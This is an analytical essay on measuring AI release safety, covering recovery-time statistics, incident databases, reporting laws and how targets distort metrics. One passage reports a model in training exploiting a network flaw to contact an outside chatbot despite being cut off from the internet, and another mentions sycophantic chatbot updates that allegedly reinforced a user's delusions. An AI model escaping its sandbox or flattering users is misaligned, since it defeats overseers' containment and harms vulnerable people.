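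Štěpán Davidovič, a reliability engineer at Google, tested how badly this affects real data in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running. Davidovič ran a Monte Carlo simulation on incident durations from three internet companies, repeating a random experiment 100,000 times per company to see how the results varied. Each round divided a company's incidents at random into two equal groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two groups' mean durations.

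Since every incident in the second group really had become shorter, a useful measure should nearly always show an improvement.

| Company | Incidents | Rounds in which the mean got worse | Rounds in which it improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At companies A and B, the mean incident duration would have risen about two times in five even if a manager had bought a tool that shortened every incident by a tenth. The manager could then easily have concluded that the tool had made things worse.

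A rough calculation shows why. Company A's incidents lasted 146 minutes on average, so a 10% reduction saves about 15 minutes. But the durations varied enormously, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 316 minutes. The difference between the means of two random groups typically varies by:

spread of the difference ≈ standard deviation × √(2 ÷ incidents per group) = 316 × √(2 ÷ 86.5) ≈ 48 minutes

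Random variation of 48 minutes can easily hide a 15-minute improvement. With the same conventions as for change failure rates, company A would need roughly 7,000 incidents in each group to detect the improvement reliably, and an AI company should have too few safety incidents for that.

Courtney Nash repeated the exercise for *The VOID Report* (2022) with data from VOID, a large public collection of software incident reports, and again concluded that mean recovery time is unreliable. Nash also found that the length of an incident had little to do with its severity. This second finding may matter more for safety, because even a perfectly measured recovery time would not show how much damage an incident did.

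Lorin Hochstein, another reliability engineer, reaches a similar view in *TTR: the out-of-control metric* (2024) using control charts, which factories use to check whether a process is stable. A control chart shows each measurement in order, with limits calculated from how much the measurements normally vary from one to the next. As long as the points stay within the limits and show no pattern, the process is stable and its average predicts reasonably well what will happen next. If points fall outside the limits, something unusual has happened and the average predicts very little. Hochstein doubts that recovery times are ever stable in this sense.

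The ticket website's ten recoveries took 4.45 hours on average, but one took 40 hours. A common rule sets the upper limit for routine variation at the mean plus 2.66 times the average difference between consecutive values. If the 40-hour recovery came somewhere in the middle of the year, consecutive values differed by 8.8 hours on average, so the limit is 4.45 + 2.66 × 8.8, or about 28 hours. The 40-hour recovery is far above that, so the team would learn more by asking what was different about that incident than by tracking the mean.

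Davidovič, Nash and Hochstein broadly agree on the remedy. Davidovič recommends choosing a measure to fit the question a company wants to answer, because no general-purpose average works. Nash suggests looking at whether the service meets the reliability its users need, and at how much effort each incident took to handle, such as how many teams had to get involved. Hochstein would rather study individual incidents closely. These approaches are harder to show on a dashboard than an average, but the simulation makes relying on an average difficult to defend.

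When there are many incidents, a median describes a typical one, which can help a company tell business customers how long to expect an outage to last. But it wouldn't have revealed the ticket website's 40-hour incident. A high percentile, such as the time within which a company resolves 90% of its incidents, does describe the slow cases, but with ten incidents it depends almost entirely on the worst one or two. Both measures are unreliable for small samples and don't help if the company starts timing incidents from the wrong point.

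Safety incidents are usually rare enough to list individually. For each one, a company could give three intervals that add up to the whole:

time from fault to full removal = time to notice + time to stop + time to clear

In the medication example, these are 240 hours, 2 hours and 24 hours. The breakdown shows immediately that the company should work on noticing.

All of these figures leave out faults that nobody has found yet, since those faults have no recovery time. If a company installs a better monitor and discovers a six-month-old fault, its average recovery time, measured from when each fault was introduced, will rise sharply even though its users are safer.

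### Fast stops and slow decisions

OpenAI has a system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its *Control Room*, published in November 2026. The system covers the company's research jobs, including training and evaluation, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes the company's wider precautions.

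The 35 seconds begin with the decision, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long that can take. A model in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's precautions, OpenAI's monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

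Detection was quick in this case, and most of the delay came between the start of the review and the stop. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten a delay of two and a half hours by less than 0.5%. A fast stop is still valuable, especially if a model could do serious damage in a minute, but it isn't evidence of a fast recovery.

Public products pose a harder problem than research jobs. OpenAI's monitors were looking for a model that reached the internet, which is a clear event. A chatbot becoming a little more flattering is less clear, and OpenAI took days to decide on the GPT-4o rollback. A company that wants a fast response should decide in advance what evidence justifies a stop and who may order one without asking anyone else.

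### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback prevents further harm from the new version but doesn't reverse the harm already done. For example, a patient who was hospitalized because the new version led them to stop taking medication is still in hospital after the team restores the old prompt.

Smaller harms also outlast the fix. After fixing Claude Code, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which partly made up for the bug that seemed to have used up those limits too quickly. But the reset didn't repair any poor code that programmers had already accepted from the tool and built into their products.

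In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it and later said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The fix stopped the leak but couldn't undo the exposure that had already happened. For a leak, the number of people exposed and how quickly the company told them matter more than the time to restore service.

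A rollback is least effective when a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already copied it and put it back online. By DORA's definition this was a rapid recovery, even though the untested model remained available. Because a company may never be able to fully remove open weights, it should report how many people downloaded them before the withdrawal and treat testing before release as its only reliable protection.

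Users can also resist the removal of a version they have grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, including some who regarded the old model as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The features that make a chatbot harmful to some people, such as constant agreement and warmth, may also be why others want to keep it. Withdrawing such a version abruptly could distress vulnerable users, but leaving it available could continue to harm them. The company may need to warn people, direct them to support and withdraw the model gradually, which is safer but would lengthen its recovery time.

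## Who records AI incidents and what the counts leave out

A company can calculate its change failure rate from its own records of releases and incidents. Customers, journalists and most regulators can't see those records, so they depend on the company's status page, user complaints, legally required reports, and databases that other people compile from the news.

### The company's own records

Of these records, only a company's internal incident tracker can reliably link an incident to a release, because the people who write it can also see the deployment log. But it contains only what employees notice and agree to call an incident. According to the National Law Review, California now requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting risks, and bans retaliation against employees who report them. These rules may add some incidents that a manager would have left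 out, but outsiders still can't read the tracker.

People outside a company can read its status page. Chu and colleagues' data from these pages are available as *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), so anyone can check their recovery times or collect newer ones the same way. But companies choose what to post, and they often post little about causes. When ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex failed on 20 April 2026, OpenAI confirmed on its status page that performance was degraded and that it was investigating, but it had not publicly identified a cause when SQ Magazine covered the outage.

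### Complaints from users

On DownDetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, nearly 4,000 people had reported the same outage by 8:01 a.m. Pacific time and more than 5,000 by 8:14. Complaints show roughly when users noticed a problem and how fast it spread, while the status page shows when the company acknowledged it and which products it thought were affected. An outsider could not have determined from either source whether a release caused the outage.

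Ookla, the company behind DownDetector, used US complaints to count "high-signal disruption days", when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The count across four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

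This doesn't mean that Claude was 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT, because a disruption day requires more than ten times a service's own median number of reports. At its April 2026 median of 1,166 reports a day, ChatGPT would need more than 11,660, while a service with a median of 50 would need just over 500. A service with the same high number of reports every day would have no disruption days. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July. If Ookla took the median over the whole period it studied, those quiet months lowered Claude's threshold for 2026, and growth in its audience would have produced some of the 39 days even if the service had been no less reliable.

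Ookla's figures are still good evidence that Claude had a bad quarter, with about 315,000 complaints. The disruption clustered partly around model releases, as someone hoping to apply the DORA metrics would want. But a new model also attracts a rush of users, so the servers may fail because of demand rather than a faulty release. Some of the largest spikes were unrelated to AI companies' releases. For example, a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 generated more than 315,000 reports in the US.

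All of this concerns service incidents. People complain to DownDetector when a chatbot doesn't answer, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has answered.

### Reports that the law requires

Governments have started to require reports of serious harm, which could eventually provide a better count. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
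|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Main high-risk obligations postponed |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
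| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
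- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition resembles the OECD's but sets a higher bar for most kinds of harm and leaves out near misses. According to AI CERTs, a training company, Article 73 gives a provider two days to report a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious outcomes.

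Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a regulated machine. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for regulated products. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before those dates.

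A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. The code of practice matters more for chatbots, because it sets out how companies with the most capable models can meet a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports about them. This should make incidents easier to count, since reports about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would go to one office instead of being split among 27 countries. None of these EU rules requires anyone to publish the individual reports.

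California's law covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Legislature describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of reportable incidents. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal hosted by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

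Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. State legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's page for that report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. After almost a year of mandatory reporting in California, the public still has no count of the incidents reported.

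New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk notes that the state may still accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. A report to New York must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The required items do not include which release caused the incident.

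The two American laws will be useful for learning about near-catastrophes, but they are a poor source for an incident rate. California could report zero critical safety incidents for 2026 even if thousands of people had followed a chatbot's bad medical advice. Lower thresholds would bring in more reports, though other industries have found that fear of penalties can keep people from reporting.

### Databases built from news

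The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists individual events and attaches news articles and other documents to each. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event that harmed or nearly harmed somebody and probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. The guide excludes wrong answers that nobody relied on. It also excludes outages, however many people complained, unless they had a consequential effect such as interrupting emergency care. Most of Ookla's 51 disruption days would therefore not qualify.

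Under their rule for near misses, an event qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, because the intervention came from outside the system. An event usually doesn't qualify if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. DORA metrics similarly exclude a faulty change that a test catches before deployment.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited by RockCyber, a security firm. Globaia notes that there were fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Entries are now coming in faster still. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering stood at 1361 at the end of January 2026, and by mid-November it had reached 1828. That is 467 new entries in nine and a half months, though many concern events from earlier years. Because such late entries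 change past totals, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the database's latest ones.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger and almost entirely automatic. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD doesn't verify the articles. Its description of the method gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in total.

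The OECD monitor's total includes some odd entries. One hazard was a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security. One incident was an anonymous story about a company that had replaced most of its programmers with Claude Fable 5. According to the automatically generated explanation, the story was unverified but counted as an incident because it described job losses. A human editor might have left out both entries. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but its total is a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed.

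The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. Because both use the same reports, a rise in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on four things:

recorded incidents = incidents per unit of exposure × exposure × detection share × reporting share

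The number of recorded AI incidents is the product of four factors: the rate of incidents per use, exposure (the amount of use), the detection share (the fraction of incidents that anyone notices), and the reporting share (the fraction of noticed incidents that somebody records). The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. A 55% rise in any one of these factors, with the others unchanged, would explain that increase, but only a rise in the rate of incidents per use would mean that AI had become more dangerous to use.

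Exposure to AI has grown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and more than 900 million in early 2026, according to ICTbusiness, a rise of at least 80%. Those dates don't match the database's years, and many incidents don't involve ChatGPT, so dividing the incident count by ChatGPT's users wouldn't give a valid rate. The user figures do show that use can grow as fast as the incident count or faster. Aviation accounts for exposure by measuring deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody publishes an equivalent of passenger miles for all AI systems.

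The reporting share depends heavily on journalists and editors. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. An editor's interests also affect which incidents are added. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around its election and worked backwards through the local news. That research was worthwhile, but it makes the number of entries a misleading way to rank countries by AI harm.

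Each entry also counts as one incident, though entries differ greatly in size. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1477, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a fake vet's bill paid.

Duplicates can also inflate the counts. The AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, about four for every incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), and its editors attach new reports to existing entries by hand. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A death linked to a chatbot that makes the news in March and leads to a lawsuit in June could therefore be counted twice there.

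Late and vague entries are the worst problem for anyone interested in releases. The May to July batch has 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. At least eight of these incidents happened in 2025 or earlier. At least seven of the titles name ChatGPT without a version. Only one is known to name a model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI updated that model repeatedly. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name.

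The GPT-4o entry concerns a man whose delusions the model allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. It is dated 28 March 2025, one day after OpenAI released the first of its two sycophantic updates, but as in Adam Raine's case, the date doesn't show whether the update was to blame. The entry appeared more than a year after that date.

### One incident in every channel

In the medication example from the discussion of recovery times, little of this information ends up in one place. An employee notices the faulty prompt on day 11. On day 18 the company publishes an explanation that describes the prompt edit but doesn't mention the patient who fell ill, because the company doesn't know about the patient. Suppose the patient lives in France, spends a week in hospital with serious complications, and talks to a newspaper on day 60. The table applies the rules as of December 2026 to this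 case.

| Channel | Does it record the incident? | When? | Does it name the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tracker | Yes, but perhaps without the patient | Day 11 | Yes |
| Status page | Probably not, because the service never went down | – | – |
| DownDetector | No | – | – |
| EU AI Office | Only if the company learns of the serious harm and its model is covered | Within 15 days of learning of it | Possibly, but not publicly |
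| California and New York | No, because the harm is far below their thresholds | – | – |
| OECD monitor | Probably, if its news service picks up the article | Within days of the article | Only if the article does |
| AI Incident Database | If somebody submits the article | Weeks or months after the article, or longer | Only if a source does |
| MIT tracker | Only after the AI Incident Database does | Later still | Only if the database's sources do |

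Suppose someone is injured after following a chatbot's advice. The company's explanation identifies the release but mentions no victim, so on its own it might not qualify for the AI Incident Database. A newspaper report names the victim but probably says only that "a chatbot" gave the advice. An editor who found both could attach them to one entry, and readers could then work out which release may have been responsible. If nobody connects them, the prompt edit looks harmless in the public record and the injury remains unexplained.

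Even organisations directly involved in an incident may not name the model or developer when they disclose it. In late October 2026, AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published an incident report within weeks but named no model or developer, because it hadn't independently verified which were involved. This was responsible, but it means nobody can use that report to link the incident to a particular release.

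### What an outsider can calculate

With enough patience, an outsider can calculate something for three of the five DORA metrics.

| Metric | What an outsider can calculate today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Nothing useful | Companies don't publish when work on a change began |
| Deployment frequency | A minimum, from model launches, release notes, published prompts and tests of model endpoints | Most prompt, filter and serving changes are invisible |
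| Failed deployment recovery time | The older MTTR, for service incidents on status pages | Few reports explain whether a deployment caused the failure |
| Change failure rate | A very wide range for a few well-documented products, such as GPT-4o | Both the failures and the releases are incomplete |
| Deployment rework rate | Nothing useful | Outsiders can't tell a planned change from a repair |

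Of the five metrics, MTTR calculated from status pages is the most reliable, though it covers all failures, not just those caused by a deployment. None of the five can be calculated for safety incidents in general.

Dividing the incidents in a public database by the releases a company has announced would give a change failure rate that mostly measures disclosure. Suppose two companies each make 100 releases a year, and 10 of each company's releases cause harm, so both have a true rate of 10%. The first announces only its 10 biggest releases, and journalists uncover five of its failures, which gives a rate of 50%. The second announces 50 releases, and two of its failures become public, which gives 4%. The second company looks more than 12 times safer, and it could lower its rate further by announcing more trivial changes or by making its failures harder for journalists to find.

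## How targets distort delivery metrics and safety metrics

A company that investigates and discloses few of its failures can report a low failure rate without trying to mislead anyone. Once a bonus, a contract or a regulator's decision depends on that rate, people also have a reason to lower it. Goodhart pressure is this incentive to improve a number without improving what it is meant to measure.

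### Where the idea comes from

In 1971 Britain's monetary authorities adopted a new way of controlling the money supply. It relied partly on a stable statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people wanted to hold, but that relationship broke down within a couple of years. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart's law, in its original form, states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The banks changed the behaviour behind the old figures without cheating, by competing harder for deposits under the new rules.

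The psychologist Donald Campbell made the harsher claim in 1979 that using a number to make social decisions exposes it to "corruption pressures" and distorts the activity it was meant to monitor (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In one of his examples, some police departments didn't record every complaint when officials judged them by the share of crimes they solved.

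A target usually makes a number less informative, and how much less depends on how people can change it. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which discussed the spread of audits in British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, the remark concerned examination performance. Taken literally, it is too strong, because employers can still learn something from exam results even though students cram.

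### Four ways a target can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, someone has a goal, such as safe releases, but can observe only a proxy for it, such as the number of reported incidents.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Delivery example | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Anyone who picks the best scores also picks luck | A manager promotes the leader of a team that had a lucky quarter | A regulator praises a company that happened to have no incidents that year |
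| Extremal | The proxy works in the usual range but not at the extremes | Weekly releases go better than monthly ones, but a team that has to release hourly can't test properly | Fewer reports usually mean fewer incidents, but no reports at all may mean that nobody is reporting |
| Causal | Somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal | A director forbids rollbacks, so the failure rate falls but the code is no better | A company makes its complaint form hard to find, so complaints fall but harm doesn't |
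| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the proxy | A team with a bonus for each deployment ships trivial changes | A manager with a bonus for few incidents files them as user misuse |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant unavoidable, because every inexact measure is partly noise:

proxy = goal + noise

Suppose 50 software teams each make 40 deployments and all have a true change failure rate of 7.5%. The chance that a given team has no failures is 0.925⁴⁰, or 4.4%, so about two of the 50 will have none. A manager who rewards those two teams would be rewarding luck, because their true failure rate is the same as the other teams'.

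If the noise in a metric is normally distributed, a better score still indicates a better team, but less strongly than it seems to. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the relationship can reverse when the gap between the metric and the goal is occasionally enormous. If these extreme gaps are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the very best scores, a higher score tends to go with a worse result. Safety records could plausibly behave this way. Most companies might leave out a similar share of their incidents while one or two leave out nearly all of them. The best record in the industry would then deserve more suspicion than a merely good one.

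Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal variant of Goodhart's law with an instrument that underestimates wind speed in winds stronger than it can tolerate. Anyone who relied on its readings would misjudge the storms that matter most. A count of zero incidents from a chatbot with 100 million conversations a month is probably a similar underestimate.

The causal and adversarial variants can involve the same act, but in the causal variant the person who relies on the number makes it unreliable, perhaps by mistake, while in the adversarial variant someone else does. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A software team with a bonus for fast recovery could do much the same by letting through faults that it knows how to fix in a minute. The ticket website's three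 recoveries took 60 minutes on average, and three extra failures of one minute each would lower that average to about 30 minutes.

### Effort moves to what counts

People can also distort a number without any trick, simply by working harder on whatever it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure:

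pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

Their main example is a dispute about paying teachers based on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

Suppose a safety engineer at a chatbot company spends 25 hours a week shipping fixes, which the company counts. The engineer spends the other 15 reading conversations to find harm that nobody has noticed yet, work the company can't measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind which task they do, so without a bonus the engineer divides the week as the manager asks. With even a small bonus per fix, every hour moved from reading to fixing raises the engineer's pay for no extra effort, so the engineer stops reading. If the work as a whole is worthless without the reading, the best bonus rate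 in the model is zero.

Real engineers care about their work, and few would stop reading altogether. Another version of the model allows for a partial shift. Leaving aside the cost of making pay uncertain, it gives:

best bonus rate = value of a measured hour − value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours displaced

If an hour of fixing is worth $100, an hour of reading conversations is worth $150, and each extra hour of fixing displaces 0.4 hours of reading, the best bonus for fixing is $100 − 0.4 × $150, or $40 an hour. If each extra hour displaces 0.8 hours of reading, the same calculation gives −$20, so any bonus does more harm than good. The two tasks may also help each other, for example if reading conversations shows the engineer what to fix. Then the displacement is negative, and a larger bonus makes sense.

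A target for incident counts creates a worse incentive than the one in the model, where the employer doesn't pay for the unmeasured task. With an incident target, every harm that the engineer finds by reading raises the count, so the engineer loses money by doing the job well.

### How to improve each metric without improving the work

Harvey's guide warns that once the DORA metrics become goals, teams may game them. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview that the metrics company DX paid for, the programmer Kent Beck argues that the damage goes beyond inaccurate numbers, because people "degrade the system to produce the number".

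The table compares the ticket website's real figures for four weeks with what its team could report by choosing more flattering ways to count.

| Metric | Real figure | What the team does | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | 10 a week | Adds 40 deployments that change only programmers' comments | 20 a week |
| Change lead time | 9 hours | Keeps work on its own computers and commits it just before it goes live | 2 hours |
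| Recovery time | 60 minutes | Closes the 110-minute incident after 40 minutes and opens a new one for the rest | 45 minutes |
| Change failure rate | 7.5% | Decides that slow searches and duplicate confirmations aren't failures | 2.5% |
| Deployment rework rate | 12.5% | Calls three of its five unplanned repairs planned | 5% |

The 40 empty deployments double the deployment frequency and halve both the change failure rate, to 3.75%, and the rework rate, to 6.25%. If each takes an hour to go live, they also cut the average lead time from nine hours to five. They therefore improve four of the five metrics and leave recovery time unchanged.

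The common advice to balance metrics against each other doesn't help against padding, because no DORA metric gets worse when a team ships changes that do nothing. Harvey recommends using several metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them", and in DX's summary, Finster wants quality measures as a guardrail for deployment frequency. Both suggestions do help against haste, since a team that rushes will see its failures rise. Harvey's other warnings, against competing with other teams and comparing very different applications, are more useful against padding because they remove part of the reason for it.

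Some ways of gaming the metrics harm users as well as the data. A team that discovers a fault on Tuesday could leave customers with it until the scheduled deployment on Friday. It can then argue that the fault needed no immediate intervention and that the repair was planned, which keeps the fault out of the change failure rate, the rework rate and the recovery time. A chatbot company could likewise wait until its next routine update to correct a prompt that makes the chatbot give bad medical advice.

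Saving up risky changes also lowers the change failure rate. Suppose a company has ten risky changes, each with a 10% chance of causing a failure, and 90 others that are practically safe. If it releases all 100 separately, it should expect one failed release, a rate of 1%. If it puts the ten risky changes into a single release, that release has a 65% chance of failing (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the expected rate falls to about 0.7%. The company still ships one faulty change on average, but several faults can now arrive together, and engineers will find it harder to tell them apart. A manager whose bonus depends on quarterly results can also hold the batch until the next quarter begins.

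### Reported incidents and true incidents

For safety incidents, the tricks matter most at the point where somebody decides whether to look for a harm and whether to write it down. Those decisions affect the detection share and the reporting share in the formula for recorded incidents. If a company's amount of use stays constant, that formula becomes:

reported incidents = true incidents × detection share × reporting share

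The table gives invented yearly figures for one chatbot company under different managers.

| Management | True incidents | Detection share | Reporting share | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Makes the product safer and watches it more closely | 16 | 80% | 90% | 11.5 |
| Discourages reports | 20 | 50% | 60% | 6 |
| Discourages reports and repeats old mistakes | 24 | 50% | 60% | 7.2 |

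The manager in the second row prevents a fifth of the incidents, but the reported count rises by 28%. That manager would have to cut true incidents by more than a third, to 12.5, to report no more than the original nine. The manager in the third row prevents no incidents but reports a third fewer.

In the last row, more incidents happen because staff learn less from those that nobody wrote up. The company still looks safer than it did at the start. With the same detection and reporting shares, true incidents could rise to 30 a year before the reported count returned to nine.

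An outsider who sees the count fall from nine to six can't tell why. A company that had cut its incidents by a third, to about 13, and kept its shares at 50% and 90% would also report six.

Under the formula, leaving a noticed incident out of the record lowers the count more than preventing one does, so the temptation to leave incidents out is strong. At the baseline, preventing one incident lowers the count by only 0.45 on average (0.5 × 0.9), because the company might not have noticed or recorded it anyway, while leaving out a noticed incident lowers the count by 1. Preventing an incident may also take an engineer months, while leaving one out takes no work. The gap widens as detection gets worse, so if the company notices only 10% of its incidents, preventing one lowers the count by just 0.09 on average.

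A company can lower its detection share without anyone lying, by having fewer people read conversations or by checking a smaller sample of them. It can likewise lower its reporting share by requiring a lawyer's signature on each report or by lengthening the form. A manager who asks about every report whether it was really an incident will probably receive fewer reports, even if the manager only wants accurate data.

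### Reasons to think safety is different

Several features of safety incidents suggest that a target would distort them more than it distorts ordinary delivery figures.

Safety incidents are rare, so each one makes up a larger share of the total. Hiding three of the ticket website's 39 or so failed deployments a year would lower the total by 8%, while hiding three of nine safety incidents would lower it by a third. That drop wouldn't look odd, because a count that averages nine typically varies by about three from year to year by chance alone.

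People often control the records used to measure their performance. A ticket website's servers log errors automatically, but at a chatbot company an employee has to read a conversation, judge whether the answer was dangerous and decide what caused it. That employee may work for the manager whose bonus depends on the metric.

User reports are a weaker check on safety metrics than on delivery metrics. Users notice when a website is down, but a patient who falls ill after following a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, or may feel too embarrassed to tell anyone.

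Reporting a safety incident also exposes a company to more harm than admitting to an outage, which loses it some goodwill. If a company writes down that its chatbot injured someone, it may have created evidence for a lawsuit and may have to notify a regulator within days.

The most worrying problem is what happens to rollbacks. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new release is giving harmful advice. Rolling it back will certainly add one failed release to the company's figures. If the engineer waits, a failure will appear only if the release really is harmful, somebody notices and somebody reports it:

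expected failures from waiting = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135

While the evidence is still uncertain, an engineer who wants a low change failure rate should therefore wait, even though rolling back would best protect users. A company that sets a target on this metric penalises rolling back.

### Reasons to think only the strength differs

All five of these features also occur in ordinary software. If the ticket website lets customers see one another's home addresses and nobody notices, the failure is as hidden as bad medical advice. The website's major failures may be rare, and its engineers also decide what to call a failure and can keep their failure rate down by hesitating to roll back a change. Ordinary software can also carry legal duties. For example, European banks have to report major IT incidents.

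Some safety incidents, however, are impossible to hide. Grok praised Hitler on a public social network, so xAI couldn't have kept others from recording it. ChatGPT users shared examples of its flattery within days.

On this view, the distortion depends on how easily people outside the company can observe the event. When they can observe it easily, the detection and reporting shares stay close to 100% whatever managers do. Suppose that for outages the shares are 98% and 95%. Preventing an outage then lowers the count by 0.93 on average, almost as much as hiding one would, and customers would contradict anyone who tried to hide it. When only the company can see an event, managers can greatly reduce both shares.

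This is the more convincing explanation of the distortion. It also helps a company see where to be careful, because it applies to any failure that only insiders can see, whether or not anyone classes it as a safety issue. For chatbots, the two views lead to similar practical conclusions, since so much of the potential harm occurs in private conversations. They would lead to different advice about public harm, such as offensive posts. If visibility is what matters, a target for public harm should do little more damage than a target for outages.

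This account doesn't adequately cover legal costs. If two incidents are equally hard for outsiders to see, a company will try harder to avoid recording the one that could lead to a lawsuit, so the size of the penalty probably matters as well as visibility.

### What evidence would settle it

A company could test the two views by planting a known number of service incidents and safety incidents in test accounts. Half of each kind would be easy for outsiders to see, and half would be visible only to staff. The company would then introduce a bonus for low incident counts and compare the share of planted incidents that staff recorded before and after the bonus.

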